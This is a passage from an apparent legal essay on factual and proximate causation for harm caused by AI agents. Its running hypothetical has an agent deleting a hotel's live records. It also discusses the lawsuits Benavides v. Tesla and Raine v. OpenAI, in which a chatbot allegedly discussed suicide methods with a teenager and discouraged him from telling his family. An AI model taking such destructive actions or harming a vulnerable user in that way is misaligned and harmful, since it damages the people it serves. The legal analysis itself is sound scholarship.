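A small change in the software can change which approvals count as causes. If the account runs a deletion as soon as the second approval arrives, the third comes too late, like agent B's command, and is not a cause. The hotel would then need a log of when each reviewer voted.

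Jane Stapleton, another tort scholar, proposed a seemingly simpler procedure, which is to remove other factors until the one being examined makes a difference. This works for the approvals, because once approval 3 is removed, removing approval 1 stops the deletion. It fails for the two contractors, because once A's command is removed, removing B's saves the records, so the procedure counts B's command as a cause of a deletion that had already happened. Wright gives the example of a woman whom one man shoots before she can drink tea that another has poisoned. Only the shooting killed her, but Stapleton's procedure would also count the poison as a cause.

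### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The NESS test leaves much to the judgement of whoever lists the conditions. The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl tried instead to define causation with structural equations, the method behind Wagner's causal models. They published a definition in 2001 and revised it in 2005. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) simplified it by requiring that, when checking whether something was a cause, other variables may be held fixed only at their actual values.

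The definition has three clauses:

- **AC1.** The suspected cause and the harm both happened.
- **AC2.** For some choice of other variables (possibly none), if those variables stay at their actual values and the suspected cause changes, the harm does not happen.
- **AC3.** The suspected cause contains nothing superfluous, so no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

Halpern writes the condition in AC2 as [*X* ← *x′*, *W* ← *w*] ¬*φ*. Here *X* is the suspected cause (one event or several together), *x′* is some value other than its actual one, *W* is the group of variables frozen at their actual values *w*, and ¬*φ* means the harm does not occur. If *W* is empty, AC2 is the ordinary but-for test.

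The two contractors need five variables, each equal to 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

- *SA*: agent A sends its command
- *SB*: agent B sends its command
- *DA*: A's command removes the records
- *DB*: B's command removes the records
- *L*: the hotel loses its records

The equations are:

*DA* = *SA*

*DB* = *SB* AND NOT *DA*

*L* = *DA* OR *DB*

On the evening in question, *SA*, *SB*, *DA* and *L* were all 1, and *DB* was 0 because B's command did not remove anything. If we freeze *DB* at 0 and change *SA* to 0, then *DA* and *L* both become 0, so AC2 holds for agent A's command. AC1 holds because the command and the loss both happened, and AC3 holds because a single event has no smaller part, so A's command was a cause. For agent B, changing *SB* to 0 leaves *DA* at 1 and the records are still lost. Freezing other variables does not help, since *DA* can only be frozen at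 1, so B's command was not a cause.

For the reviewers, let *V1*, *V2* and *V3* stand for the three approvals:

*L* = 1 if *V1* + *V2* + *V3* ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

All three variables were 1, meaning that all three approvals were given. Changing *V1* alone leaves two approvals, which are still enough for the records to be lost, so *V1* does not satisfy AC2. The same is true of *V2* and *V3*. Changing *V1* and *V2* together leaves one approval and saves the records, so that pair satisfies AC2. It also satisfies AC3, because neither member satisfies AC2 alone. The same holds for the other two pairs, so each pair is a cause and each approval is only part of a cause. All three approvals together are not a cause, because AC3 excludes any set with an unnecessary member.

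Halpern notes that what people call causes in everyday speech are often parts of causes in this sense, so calling an approval part of a cause does not excuse the reviewer who gave it. But the term does separate parts of causes from full causes, which the NESS test does not do. If the account had required all three approvals, each would have been a full cause, because any one reviewer could have stopped the deletion.

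### Objections to the two accounts

The NESS test and the Halpern-Pearl definition usually give the same result. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, gave conditions under which a formal version of the NESS test matches the earlier Halpern-Pearl definition, and all the examples that he and Pearl had considered meet them. The 2015 version of the definition can give different results from the test. In one of Halpern's examples, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. If killing the fish takes 120 kilograms, both companies are but-for causes. If it takes 50, the two are a joint cause under the 2015 version.

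The difficult case is the one in which 80 kilograms is enough to kill the fish. Company A is then a but-for cause, since B's 60 kilograms would not have killed them. Under Halpern's definition, B is neither a cause nor part of one, because A's 100 kilograms would have killed the fish whatever B did. Wright's method makes B a cause, since B's 60 kilograms and 20 of A's are together sufficient to kill the fish, and B's share is necessary to that total. Halpern concedes that the law would typically count B as a contributor. Wright's answer seems better here, because B's pollutant was in the water that killed the fish, whereas agent B's command never affected the records.

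The word "sufficient" makes the NESS test hard to apply to AI agents. Wright means that every condition in a causal generalisation must actually have been present, which he spelled out in 2001 after Richard Fumerton and Ken Kress pressed him on it. But one must already understand how deletion works to know that the generalisation about deletions includes the records' still being there. That is harder to establish for an AI agent's choices than for a storage volume. If an agent deletes live records in 10 runs out of 100, the owner's instruction, the key and the missing approvals were not sufficient for a deletion, because the same conditions usually end harmlessly. The best repair is to count the model's random choices that evening as further conditions, which makes the set sufficient and the owner's acts necessary members of it. Halpern's framework can do the same by treating the random choices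 as factors fixed outside the causal model. Nobody can check either analysis, however, unless those choices were recorded.

The main weakness of the Halpern-Pearl definition is that its result depends on which variables the analyst includes. If someone had described the two contractors with a single equation, *L* = *SA* OR *SB*, the agents would look exactly alike, and each command would be part of a joint cause. A is the only cause here because the model includes *DA* and *DB*, which an analyst adds after learning that A's command arrived first.

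Extra variables can also turn part of a cause into a full cause, even though the events of the evening are unchanged. Suppose the model has one variable for each combination of reviewers that could have released the deletion, such as "reviewers 2 and 3 only". That combination did not occur, so its variable was 0. If we hold it at 0 and withdraw approval 1, no combination is left to release the deletion, so approval 1 is a full cause.

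In Halpern's example, lightning and an arsonist's match each suffice to burn down a forest. If an analyst adds a variable for "match without lightning", the lightning becomes a cause and the match is not even part of one. Halpern considers this a feature, because the variables show what the analyst cares about. In a trial it would be a serious problem, because the arsonist's expert would choose that model. A judge would have to decide which variables belong in the model before applying the definition, which offers little help with that decision.

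The definition also needs a view of what is normal. Halpern discusses a case in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, and an assassin, who wants to make the bodyguard look good, adds poison only because the antidote is there. The victim survives. If we hold the assassin's act fixed and remove the antidote, the victim dies, so the antidote counts as a cause of survival, even though there would have been no poison without it. Halpern solves this by disregarding imagined situations that are less normal than what happened, such as one in which the assassin adds poison without the antidote.

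A cleaning agent that deletes files only after a backup agent has copied them has the same structure. Whether the backup "saved" the files depends on whether it would be abnormal for the cleaner to delete without one. If the cleaner's instructions forbid this but it does so in 10 runs out of 100, such a deletion is abnormal by the rule but, judged by frequency, uncommon and not very strange. The equations do not determine which standard to use, and people have had little time to form settled expectations of AI agents. Halpern writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one, only that it is useful.

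### Degrees of responsibility

A yes-or-no verdict treats a reviewer whose vote was one of three the same as one whose vote was decisive. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, replace it with a number:

Degree of responsibility = 1 / (*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the candidate cause. Anything that was not a cause scores 0. The measure uses the 2001 definition, which lets the analyst change other variables as well as freeze them, so each approval counts as a cause in its own right. Approval 1 would matter only if one other reviewer had refused. That is one change, so *k* is 1 and each approval scores 1/2. Agent A scores 1 because leaving *DB* at its actual value is not a change.

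Chockler and Halpern illustrate this with an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, any one supporter could have changed the result, so *k* is 0 and each scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other supporters must switch before one more vote matters, so each scores 1/6.

| Suspected cause | But-for test | NESS test | Halpern (2015) | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's command | No | Cause | Cause | 1 |
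| Agent B's command | No | Not a cause | Not a cause | 0 |
| Each of three approvals | No | Cause | Part of a cause | 1/2 |
| Company B's 60 kg, where 80 kg kills the fish | No | Cause | Not a cause | 1/2, or 0 if company A could only have dumped 100 kg or nothing |

These scores are not shares of the blame or of the compensation. The three approvals' scores add up to 1.5, and would add up to 3 if all three approvals had been required. The scores also fall as a firm adds reviewers. With nine reviewers, two approvals required and all nine in favour, seven others would have to refuse before one vote mattered, so each approval scores only 1/8. A supplier could cite that figure in its defence, even though its reviewer had approved the same deletion with the same care as in the three-reviewer case. Counting changes also leaves out how likely they were. If all nine reviewers run on the same model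 and almost always agree, seven refusals and one approval among the other eight would be very unlikely.

Chockler and Halpern define blame separately from responsibility, as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected given their beliefs. Suppose one of the three reviewers is an employee who approves the deletion, believing that the other two will decide independently and that each is equally likely to approve or refuse. There is a 25% chance that both approve, which gives a score of 1/2; a 50% chance that exactly one does, which gives 1; and a 25% chance that neither does, which gives 0 because nothing is deleted. The expected score, and so the employee's degree of blame, is 5/8. It falls to 1/2 once the employee knows that all three approved.

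Blame can differ sharply from responsibility because it depends on belief. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes a firing squad in which only one marksman has a live bullet. A marksman who wrongly believes that he has it has a degree of blame of 1 relative to his own beliefs, though his degree of responsibility for the death is 0.

Some evidence suggests that people reason this way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of research in the social sciences, describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a game of counting triangles. Chockler and Halpern's measure was better at predicting how participants assigned responsibility to group members than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far each player's count was from the correct one. This supports the measure as a description of people's judgements, but does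 not settle whether a court should adopt it.

### "Another model would have done the same"

A developer whose agent deleted the records may argue that any other leading model, given the same instruction and key, would have deleted them too. If that were a good defence, every developer could use it, and the hotel would have no claim against any of them.

The rival model doesn't change who caused the deletion. Nobody had switched it on, so it was not part of any set of conditions that actually existed. In Halpern's terms, the variable for "the rival deletes the records" was 0, and if we hold it at 0, the records survive when the developer's agent leaves them alone. The rival is a weaker excuse than agent B, which had sent a command.

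The facts may not support the argument either. If a rival model deletes live records in 10 out of 100 runs, there was only about a 10% chance that it would have done so that Friday. The developer would need to show that something in the firm's account, such as a misleading label on the hotel's volume, would have led most models to make the same mistake.

Wright insists that the careless part of the conduct must itself have contributed to the loss. The developer therefore has a stronger defence on factual cause if models that had passed tests for destructive actions would also have deleted the records, because skipping those tests then probably made no difference. The strength of this defence depends on which models the developer uses for comparison. Properly tested rivals are evidence of what careful development would have achieved, but if the rivals skipped the same tests, their failures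 may show only that the whole industry was careless.

Replaceability might also affect the amount of compensation. Sebok (2024), in *Damages*, discusses a draft on remedies from the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers, judges and academics whose Restatements summarise American common law. Under the draft, courts should not use hypothetical events to cut off damages for losses that actually occurred. A rival model that never ran is such an event, but Agent B's command is not, because it was sent.

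When a later event would have caused the same loss, the draft bases how much the first contractor pays on whether that event was someone's fault. If B's contractor was careless, A's contractor pays for the whole loss. If B's deletion was nobody's fault, A's contractor pays only for the loss up to that point, which here is one minute without the records. The cases behind the draft mostly concern injured people, so a court might not apply this rule to data.

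Sebok cannot see why the first wrongdoer should benefit from bad luck but not from a second wrongdoer. He imagines a defendant who ends the career of a basketball player with a five-year contract at $1 million a year. A year later, just before the trial, a second event occurs that would have ended the career anyway. The first defendant owes $1 million if the second event was natural and $5 million if it was medical malpractice. The contrast is even harder to justify with AI agents, since the same deletion by agent B could be careless or innocent depending on how well B's contractor had tested the agent.

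### Multiple sufficient causes in American law

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* keeps the but-for test as its standard and supplements it with section 27, under which each of several acts counts as a factual cause if it alone would have caused the physical harm at the same time. *COVID-19 and the Problem of Multiple Sufficient Causes* (Kohn, 2022) identifies *Anderson v. Minneapolis* (1920) as the leading case. In that case, sparks from a railway engine started a fire, which merged with another of unknown origin and burnt the claimant's property. The court treated the railway as a cause although the other fire would have done the same damage.

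Two agents that deleted the records in the same instant would fit section 27 well, provided that a court accepted lost data as physical harm. Agent B would not fit, because it would have done the harm a minute later. The three approvals fit less easily, since none would have been enough alone, but the official commentary would cover them because it extends the section to acts that are sufficient only in combination. However, Weigand, a practising lawyer, urged restraint in replacing the but-for test after reviewing the Restatement's approach and the Massachusetts cases that ask whether conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm.

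If the logs do not show whether A's command or B's arrived first, the hotel could sue both contractors. The Restatement moves the burden of proof to the defendants when a claimant sues everyone whose wrongful conduct exposed it to the risk, proves that at least one of them caused the harm, and cannot reasonably be expected to prove which. Each contractor would then have to show that its own agent's command arrived second.

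American lawyers disagree about what should happen when one sufficient cause is careless and the other is innocent. Kohn reported in 2022 that the Institute was debating whether to bar recovery in such cases. She objected, giving the example of a nursing home resident who dies of COVID-19 after exposure both to staff whom the home had carelessly left without protective equipment and to another resident, whose brain injury prevented her from understanding the risk. If an innocent cause defeats the claim, the home avoids liability by pointing to the other resident. Careless companies could avoid liability in the same way by pointing to an AI agent, because an agent cannot be negligent. Suppose both contractors' agents delete the records at once, and only contractor A was careless. A could point to B's agent, and because B had taken every precaution, the hotel would recover from neither. The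 remedies draft that Sebok discusses leaves open the question of damages in this situation.

### Material contribution in English law

English courts have a doctrine of material contribution to damage, which is distinct from the contribution to risk in *Fairchild*. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies where several parties, each in breach of a duty, have contributed to a single harm and no contribution was necessary or sufficient alone. The claimant need only show that a party's breach probably made a material contribution. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce added a discussion of the doctrine to the final version of its statement and saw "no reason in principle" why courts could not apply it to harm caused by AI.

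The doctrine comes from *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), in which a worker developed lung disease after breathing silica dust from two sources. Foster (2022), in *Material Contribution in Bonnington*, argues that lawyers have misread the case and that it is an example of but-for causation. His reading is easiest to accept for a disease that gets worse with each dose, because less dust would have meant less disease. That reasoning would not help the hotel, whose records were either there or gone. But the Supreme Court has accepted in insurance law that a cause need be neither necessary nor sufficient by itself. *The Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd and Others*, on business losses in the COVID-19 pandemic, held that an insured event could be a proximate cause of a loss it produced only in combination with many similar uninsured events. Mishcon de Reya add that the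 court has recently endorsed material contribution as a more general principle.

*New tech old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) summarises the Taskforce's illustration, in which two waste plants, one run by people and one by an AI system, carelessly discharge equal amounts into a river and together push the pollution above a threshold. If one plant's waste alone would have stayed below the threshold, each plant is a but-for cause. If it would have exceeded the threshold, each plant was sufficient alone. The illustration is therefore less helpful than it looks, because two equal contributions cannot each be both unnecessary and insufficient. An example of that needs at least three contributions, as in the case of the three approvals.

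Mandagere gives two conditions for the doctrine: there must be several wrongdoers, and their combined conduct must have been necessary for the damage. The hotel meets both if at least two of the three companies ran their reviewers carelessly, because without those companies' approvals at most one vote remains, too few to release the deletion. If only one company was careless and the other two reviewers made mistakes that nobody could reasonably have prevented, the hotel's claim fails, because the two innocent approvals would have released the deletion anyway.

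Only people and companies count as wrongdoers, so much of the apparent redundancy among AI agents disappears once a court identifies who ran them. If the booking firm had carelessly set up all three reviewers itself, a court could apply the ordinary but-for test by asking what would have happened if the firm had set them all up with proper care. The test would also work against a developer whose model all three companies had used, if the developer's carelessness had caused a single flaw that led every reviewer to approve.

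## Proximate cause and distant contributors

The but-for test identifies many causes in the hotel case, so courts use a second test, proximate cause, to select those close enough to the harm. American courts usually reason that liability has to stop somewhere because the consequences of an act "go forward to eternity" (quoted in Abungu, 2026, *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*).

The proximate cause requirement matters most for distal causes, such as the developer's decision, which may have come a year before the deletion. A long delay does not by itself protect a defendant. If a builder leaves out a bolt and the bridge falls ten years later, the missing bolt can still be a proximate cause. Courts have used three main tests to decide whether a cause is close enough to the harm to count as proximate.

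### Directness, foreseeability and risk

Under the oldest test, a careless person is liable for the direct consequences of an act, however surprising. In *Re Polemis* (1921), workers unloading a ship let a plank fall into the hold. It struck a spark that lit petrol vapour, and the fire destroyed the ship. Nobody could have expected a falling plank to start a fire, but the English Court of Appeal held the ship's charterers liable because the fire followed directly from the fall. A consequence is not direct if an independent event comes between it and the act.

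Foreseeability replaced directness in *The Wagon Mound* (1961). A ship's crew carelessly spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour, and it drifted to a wharf where men were welding. Molten metal ignited cotton waste floating in the oil, and the wharf burned. The Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, accepted the trial judge's finding that the ship's operators could not reasonably have known the oil would burn on water. They were not liable for the fire, although they could have expected the oil to foul the wharf.

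The result depended on the evidence as much as on the rule. In a second case about the same fire, the owners of two damaged ships persuaded the Privy Council that a competent ship's engineer would have recognised a small but real risk of fire, and the operators lost. A developer whose own trials had produced one deletion in a thousand runs would be in a similar position, because it would know the risk was small but real.

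The third test, in section 29 of the *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the Restatement's example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. Handing her the gun was careless because she might shoot someone. The broken toe did not result from that risk, so the hunter is not liable for it.

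The last two tests usually give the same result, because conduct is careless only if it creates a risk that a reasonable person would foresee. They can give different results when the harm involves a coincidence. The table applies all three tests to the owner's decision to switch off approvals, treating the agent as the owner's tool and assuming that the decision passes the but-for test.

| What happens | Direct? | Foreseeable? | Within the risk? |
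|---|---|---|---|
| The agent deletes the hotel's records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The deletion sets off a hidden fault in the provider's hardware, which starts a fire | Yes | No | No |
| With no approval to wait for, the agent moves the records on Saturday instead of Monday, and a power cut corrupts them | No | Yes, because power cuts are common | No |

The power cut shows why the Restatement's test is the best of the three. Any owner can foresee a power cut, but one is as likely on Monday as on Saturday and approvals don't prevent it, so the owner was careless about a different danger. By the same test, the developer's carelessness is a proximate cause of the deletion if it is a factual cause, because testing for destructive actions is meant to stop the agent destroying things.

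### The last cause in time

A proximate cause need not be the last event before the harm, even though "proximate" means "nearest". English judges had accepted this by 1773, when they decided *Scott v. Shepherd*. Shepherd threw a lighted firework into a crowded market house, where it landed on a stall. A bystander picked it up and threw it away from himself. It landed on another stall, whose owner did the same, and it exploded in Scott's face and put out his eye. The court held Shepherd liable despite the two later throws. Abungu finds an early form of the foreseeability test in Justice Blackstone's dissent, which suggested that a later act need not break the causal link if the injury was a predictable result of the first act.

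Abungu also mentions a 1938 New York case, *In re Guardian Casualty Co.*, in which a taxi crashed into a building and loosened a stone, which fell and killed a bystander while people were removing the taxi. Although the removal came after the crash, the court treated the death as a foreseeable result of the crash.

In the hotel's case, suppose a receptionist's computer still held a temporary copy of the bookings on Saturday morning, and she wiped it by restarting the machine. Her restart would be the last but-for cause of the loss, but not a proximate cause, because restarting a computer is not careless. The owner and the developer acted earlier, but each created the danger that led to the loss. The agent's command also came after their decisions, so a further question is whether its choice to delete could be an intervening act that excuses them.

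### How the harm is described

Foreseeability depends heavily on how someone describes the harm. Abungu expects claimants in AI cases to describe the risk in general terms and defendants to describe the particular chain of events. The developer could truthfully say that nobody expected its agent to delete this volume with this command, and the hotel could reply, also truthfully, that anyone would expect an untested agent with a powerful key to take a destructive action eventually.

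| Description of the event | Could the developer have foreseen it? |
|---|---|
| The agent deletes this volume with this command | No |
| The agent deletes live data that it takes for unused data | Probably, as tests for destructive actions would normally cover this |
| The agent takes a destructive action | Yes |
| The agent causes some harm | Yes, but so could almost any product |

Any accident can look improbable if it is described in enough detail. If the agent deletes live records in 10 runs out of 100, it might delete this particular volume with this particular command in only one run out of 1,000, though both figures describe the same accident.

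How often the agent runs also affects who can foresee an accident. If customers run it 100,000 times a week, an accident with a one in 100,000 chance per run will happen about once a week. The developer can foresee that it will happen to someone, while an owner who runs the agent once can reasonably ignore the risk. A distant contributor may therefore be better placed to foresee the harm than the person who gave the instruction.

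Judges have not always described the harm at the same level of detail. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. The lamp exploded and burned him badly. The House of Lords allowed his claim because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not. A year later, in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*, a cover slid into a bath of extremely hot liquid, which soon erupted and burned a worker. The Court of Appeal rejected his claim because his employer could foresee a splash but not an eruption. If the judges had described both injuries simply as burns, both claimants would have won.

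The Restatement's test helps here because the reason the conduct was careless determines how the harm is described. If the hotel complains that the developer skipped tests for destructive actions, the relevant harm is a destructive action. Naming the exact command would be too narrow, since no one runs such tests to guard against one command on one account, while "some harm" would be too broad because it would also cover a misspelt email.

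Lawyers can still argue about how wide the original risk was, but a claimant who describes it broadly will find carelessness harder to prove. If the hotel says that the developer was careless to release an agent that might do any harm at all, almost every injury falls within the risk, but the hotel must then prove that a reasonable company would not have released the agent.

### Abungu's argument

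A developer can strengthen its defence by pointing out that even its own engineers cannot predict what the agent will do. As Abungu recounts, Bathaee asked how a reasonable person could be expected to foresee a system's behaviour when its builders cannot. Abungu replies that the builders chose to make the system unpredictable.

The argument starts from abstraction, the engineering practice of defining a component by its inputs, its outputs and the relation between them, and ignoring everything else. In an example Abungu borrows from the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and two co-authors, the design of a coffee machine specifies water and beans as inputs and coffee as the output, but not where the water comes from. Developers of AI agents make a similar choice when they set a measure of success and let training find ways to meet it. They get a more capable system but lose much of their ability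 to explain or predict it. Abungu concludes that developers should not escape liability by citing unpredictability they accepted in exchange for performance.

This overstates how much choice developers have. Abungu lists decision trees and rule-based models among the more transparent alternatives, but no decision tree can take the instruction "cut the cloud bill" and work out what to do. The realistic alternative to an unpredictable agent is often no agent, or one with less power. A weaker version of the argument is more convincing. If a developer knows its agent will sometimes do things nobody anticipated, it can foresee that some of them will be harmful, even if it cannot say which.

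Abungu makes three proposals for American negligence claims, limited to cases in which an autonomous agent injures a person and the victim sues the developer:

1. Courts should keep the existing rules wherever they already favour claimants. In Oregon, for example, judges in effect presume that harm is foreseeable when they decide whether the defendant owed a duty of care.
2. Where the rules on duty make it hard to sue, courts should relax them. Judges in states such as New York examine the details of each case before they recognise a duty. Abungu would have them treat as foreseeable any personal injury that results from an agent's misuse, malfunction or misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with what people intended). In states such as Iowa and Nebraska, where judges presume a duty but can set it aside for policy reasons, only extraordinary reasons such as national security should be enough.
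3. Courts should keep the detailed factual inquiry for breach and proximate cause, which juries usually decide.

Abungu illustrates the second proposal with a hospital whose scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the list for surgery, and the patient dies. Under New York's approach, the developer might win before trial by arguing that no one could have anticipated this particular error. Abungu's proposal treats the death as a personal injury caused by a malfunctioning agent, so the developer owed a duty and the case can go to a jury.

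One objection is that these categories make every injury foreseeable, since it is hard to think of an injury caused by an agent that does not involve misuse, malfunction or misalignment. Abungu answers that the duty would cover only personal injury, and that the claimant would still have to prove breach and proximate cause. That is a fair answer on duty, but it moves the dispute to a later stage. Abungu lists "an unexpected chain of events" among the reasons why claimants lose on proximate cause, and the hospital's supplier would argue exactly that to the jury. Abungu believes that juries already treat both sides fairly on this point, but supports the claim mainly with the wording of the legal tests, not with evidence of how juries decide.

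Gabriel Weil, another legal scholar, would change proximate cause itself so that a developer is liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if the specific harm was unforeseeable. This deals more directly with the problem of description, but it needs a limit on how general the risk may be, which the Restatement's test could supply.

Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating also object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful, because nobody can guard against what they cannot foresee. Abungu partly agrees but thinks liability could encourage general precautions, such as making models more transparent. The 48-hour delay that Railway added after the PocketOS deletion is a better example, because it protects customers even from mistakes no one imagined.

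The hotel would gain nothing from Abungu's proposals, because nobody was hurt.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A jury considered these ideas in *Benavides v. Tesla*. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida. The car had Autopilot, a system that helps with steering and speed while the driver supervises. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit an SUV parked on the shoulder, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Both were standing beside the SUV.

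In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. According to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), the jury awarded $19.5 million against Tesla to Benavides's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. These sums are Tesla's third of about $129 million in compensatory damages. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million. McGee had already settled with the claimants.

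Tesla's main argument was that McGee was the only cause. Under Florida law, a manufacturer is not liable even for a defective product if someone else was the sole proximate cause of the accident. The claimants said that the car should have had three further features, and Tesla (2025) argued in its post-trial motion that none would have prevented the crash:

- **A geofence**, which would have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it was not designed for. Tesla replied that McGee drove this road every week, knew about the stop sign and would have driven just as recklessly without Autopilot.
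- **Camera-based monitoring of the driver.** Tesla replied that McGee had his hands on the wheel for the last 20 seconds and his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the cruise control. It called the idea that a camera would have made him look up "what-if supposition".
- **Automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane.** Tesla replied that no car sold in 2019 could have stopped in those conditions.

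All three replies are about factual cause, because each is a claim that the crash would have happened anyway. They therefore depend on the same kind of evidence as the reruns of an AI agent. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) was strict about how closely an experiment had to match the accident. In June 2025 it excluded tests in which other makers' cars approached the back of a target at 25 mph in daylight, but admitted tests at night, at about 61 mph, towards the side of a parked SUV.

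Mary Cummings, one of the claimants' experts, said that McGee had become complacent and thought the car would make up for his lapses. She also said that changes Tesla made in a later recall would "probably" have prevented the crash, because the car would probably have suspended his use of Autopilot that day. But she admitted that she had no scientific study showing that the name "Autopilot" confused drivers.

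On proximate cause, Tesla argued that Autopilot had at most given McGee an opportunity to be careless. Tesla described a man speeding through a stop sign in the dark with his foot on the accelerator while he felt around for a phone, whereas the claimants described him in more general terms, as a driver who trusted Autopilot too much and stopped watching the road.

The claimants' description fits better with what regulators had said about the danger. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that six carmakers limit automated systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways of detecting when drivers stopped paying attention. If Tesla's failure to take these steps made the car defective, a crash by an inattentive driver on an unsuitable road is well within the risk. The court also noted findings by the National Highway Traffic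 Safety Administration that Autopilot did not do enough to keep drivers attentive. These are weaker evidence of what Tesla could foresee, because the agency reached them after the 2019 crash.

The June 2025 ruling had allowed the main claims to go to trial. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes the ruling as largely rejecting the theory that the driver alone was to blame. In an earlier trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the driver had been drinking, the jury found that Tesla was not to blame. Benavides and Angulo, by contrast, were bystanders who had no part in how McGee drove.

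In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. Business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026, and no decision had been reported by early December.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that the crash would never have happened if McGee had watched the road. This is true, but it shows only that his inattention was a but-for cause. A crash can have several such causes, and the jury treated this one as having at least two when it split responsibility. The brief's stronger argument is that foreseeability alone cannot be enough for liability, because every carmaker can foresee reckless drivers and would become the insurer of all the accidents they cause. The claimants' theory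 is limited enough to meet this objection, because it ties Tesla's liability to features missing from a system that itself encouraged drivers to relax.

The Chamber also warns that Tesla might have avoided liability by leaving out driver assistance, and that doing so could have led to more deaths. This argument concerns what the law should encourage, and it does not show that the missing features made no difference that night.

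A second brief, by the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), addresses only the punitive damages. The appeal court could therefore reduce or remove the $200 million without changing the finding on causation.

The developer of the hotel's agent would probably blame the owner, as Tesla blamed McGee. It would argue that the owner switched off the safeguard and stopped watching, and that any agent is dangerous when used that way. The outcome would depend on whether the developer could have foreseen owners doing this and had left out protections that would have worked anyway. A warning before approvals are turned off might not have stopped this owner, but a model that had passed tests for avoiding destructive actions might have left the records alone even with no one watching.

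### *Raine v. OpenAI*

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the last human act before the harm was the victim's own. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. They allege that the chatbot discussed methods of suicide with him, discouraged him from confiding in his family and offered to help him write a note. They also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm but the company never ended the conversations. In October 2025 they added an allegation that OpenAI had deliberately weakened its safeguards.

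OpenAI filed its answer in November 2025 and denied causing the death. It said that Adam had misused the product in breach of its terms, that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. No court had yet tested either side's account.

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as a superseding cause, an intervening act that relieves earlier wrongdoers of liability. They reasoned that a person who decides to die has made a free choice. The rule has exceptions for defendants, such as hospitals and jails, that have a duty to protect the person from suicide, and for defendants whose wrongdoing caused a mental illness that left the victim unable to resist the impulse. In California, *Tate v. Canonica* (1960) also allowed a claim where the defendant meant to cause serious mental distress and that distress was a substantial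 factor in the suicide. Alleging that OpenAI weakened its safeguards on purpose is not the same as alleging that it meant to cause anyone distress, so *Tate* may not help the parents much on that point.

English law has moved further from the traditional rule. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis* (1999), a prisoner whom the police knew to be a suicide risk killed himself in his cell. The House of Lords held that his act did not break the causal link, because the police had a duty to guard against that act. The court halved the damages to reflect his own responsibility. In *Corr v IBC Vehicles* (2008), a worker became severely depressed after a machine injured him and killed himself almost six years later. His employer was liable for the death even though it had no special duty to prevent suicide.

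The reasoning in *Reeves* resembles the Restatement's test. If ChatGPT's design was defective because it might encourage a suicidal user, the risk of suicide is what made it defective, and treating a suicide as a superseding cause would leave that part of the duty with no effect. It is harder to establish that OpenAI owed such a duty in the first place. The police in *Reeves* had custody of the prisoner and knew about his condition, while OpenAI supplies a product to more than a billion people. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), the California Supreme Court held that church counsellors had no duty to prevent the suicide of a young man they had advised. OpenAI could argue that it was even further removed from Adam than the counsellors were from that man. Adam's parents could reply that the church had not built a product and that, by their account, OpenAI's systems had identified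 the danger in Adam's messages.

Even if the parents won on all of this, factual cause would still be in dispute. OpenAI's points about their son's earlier suicidal thoughts and the advice to seek help suggest that he might have died anyway. The parents would have to show that a safer design, such as one that ended the conversations or alerted someone, would probably have saved him. Experts could test how a safer version would have replied to his messages, but not how he would have responded.

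Other families have brought similar claims. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reports that a mother alleges the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. In October 2026 Tech Justice Law, which represents claimants, announced three more lawsuits against OpenAI in San Francisco, including one over the death of a 15-year-old.

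## Whether the AI system's own choice excuses the people behind it

In the hotel's case, the owner and the developer could borrow the reasoning of the older suicide cases and argue that the AI agent, not they, chose to delete the records. In full, the argument runs:

1. If someone freely chooses to do harm, the people who acted earlier are not its legal cause.
2. The AI agent freely chose to delete the records.
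3. The people who built and deployed the agent are therefore not the legal cause of the loss.

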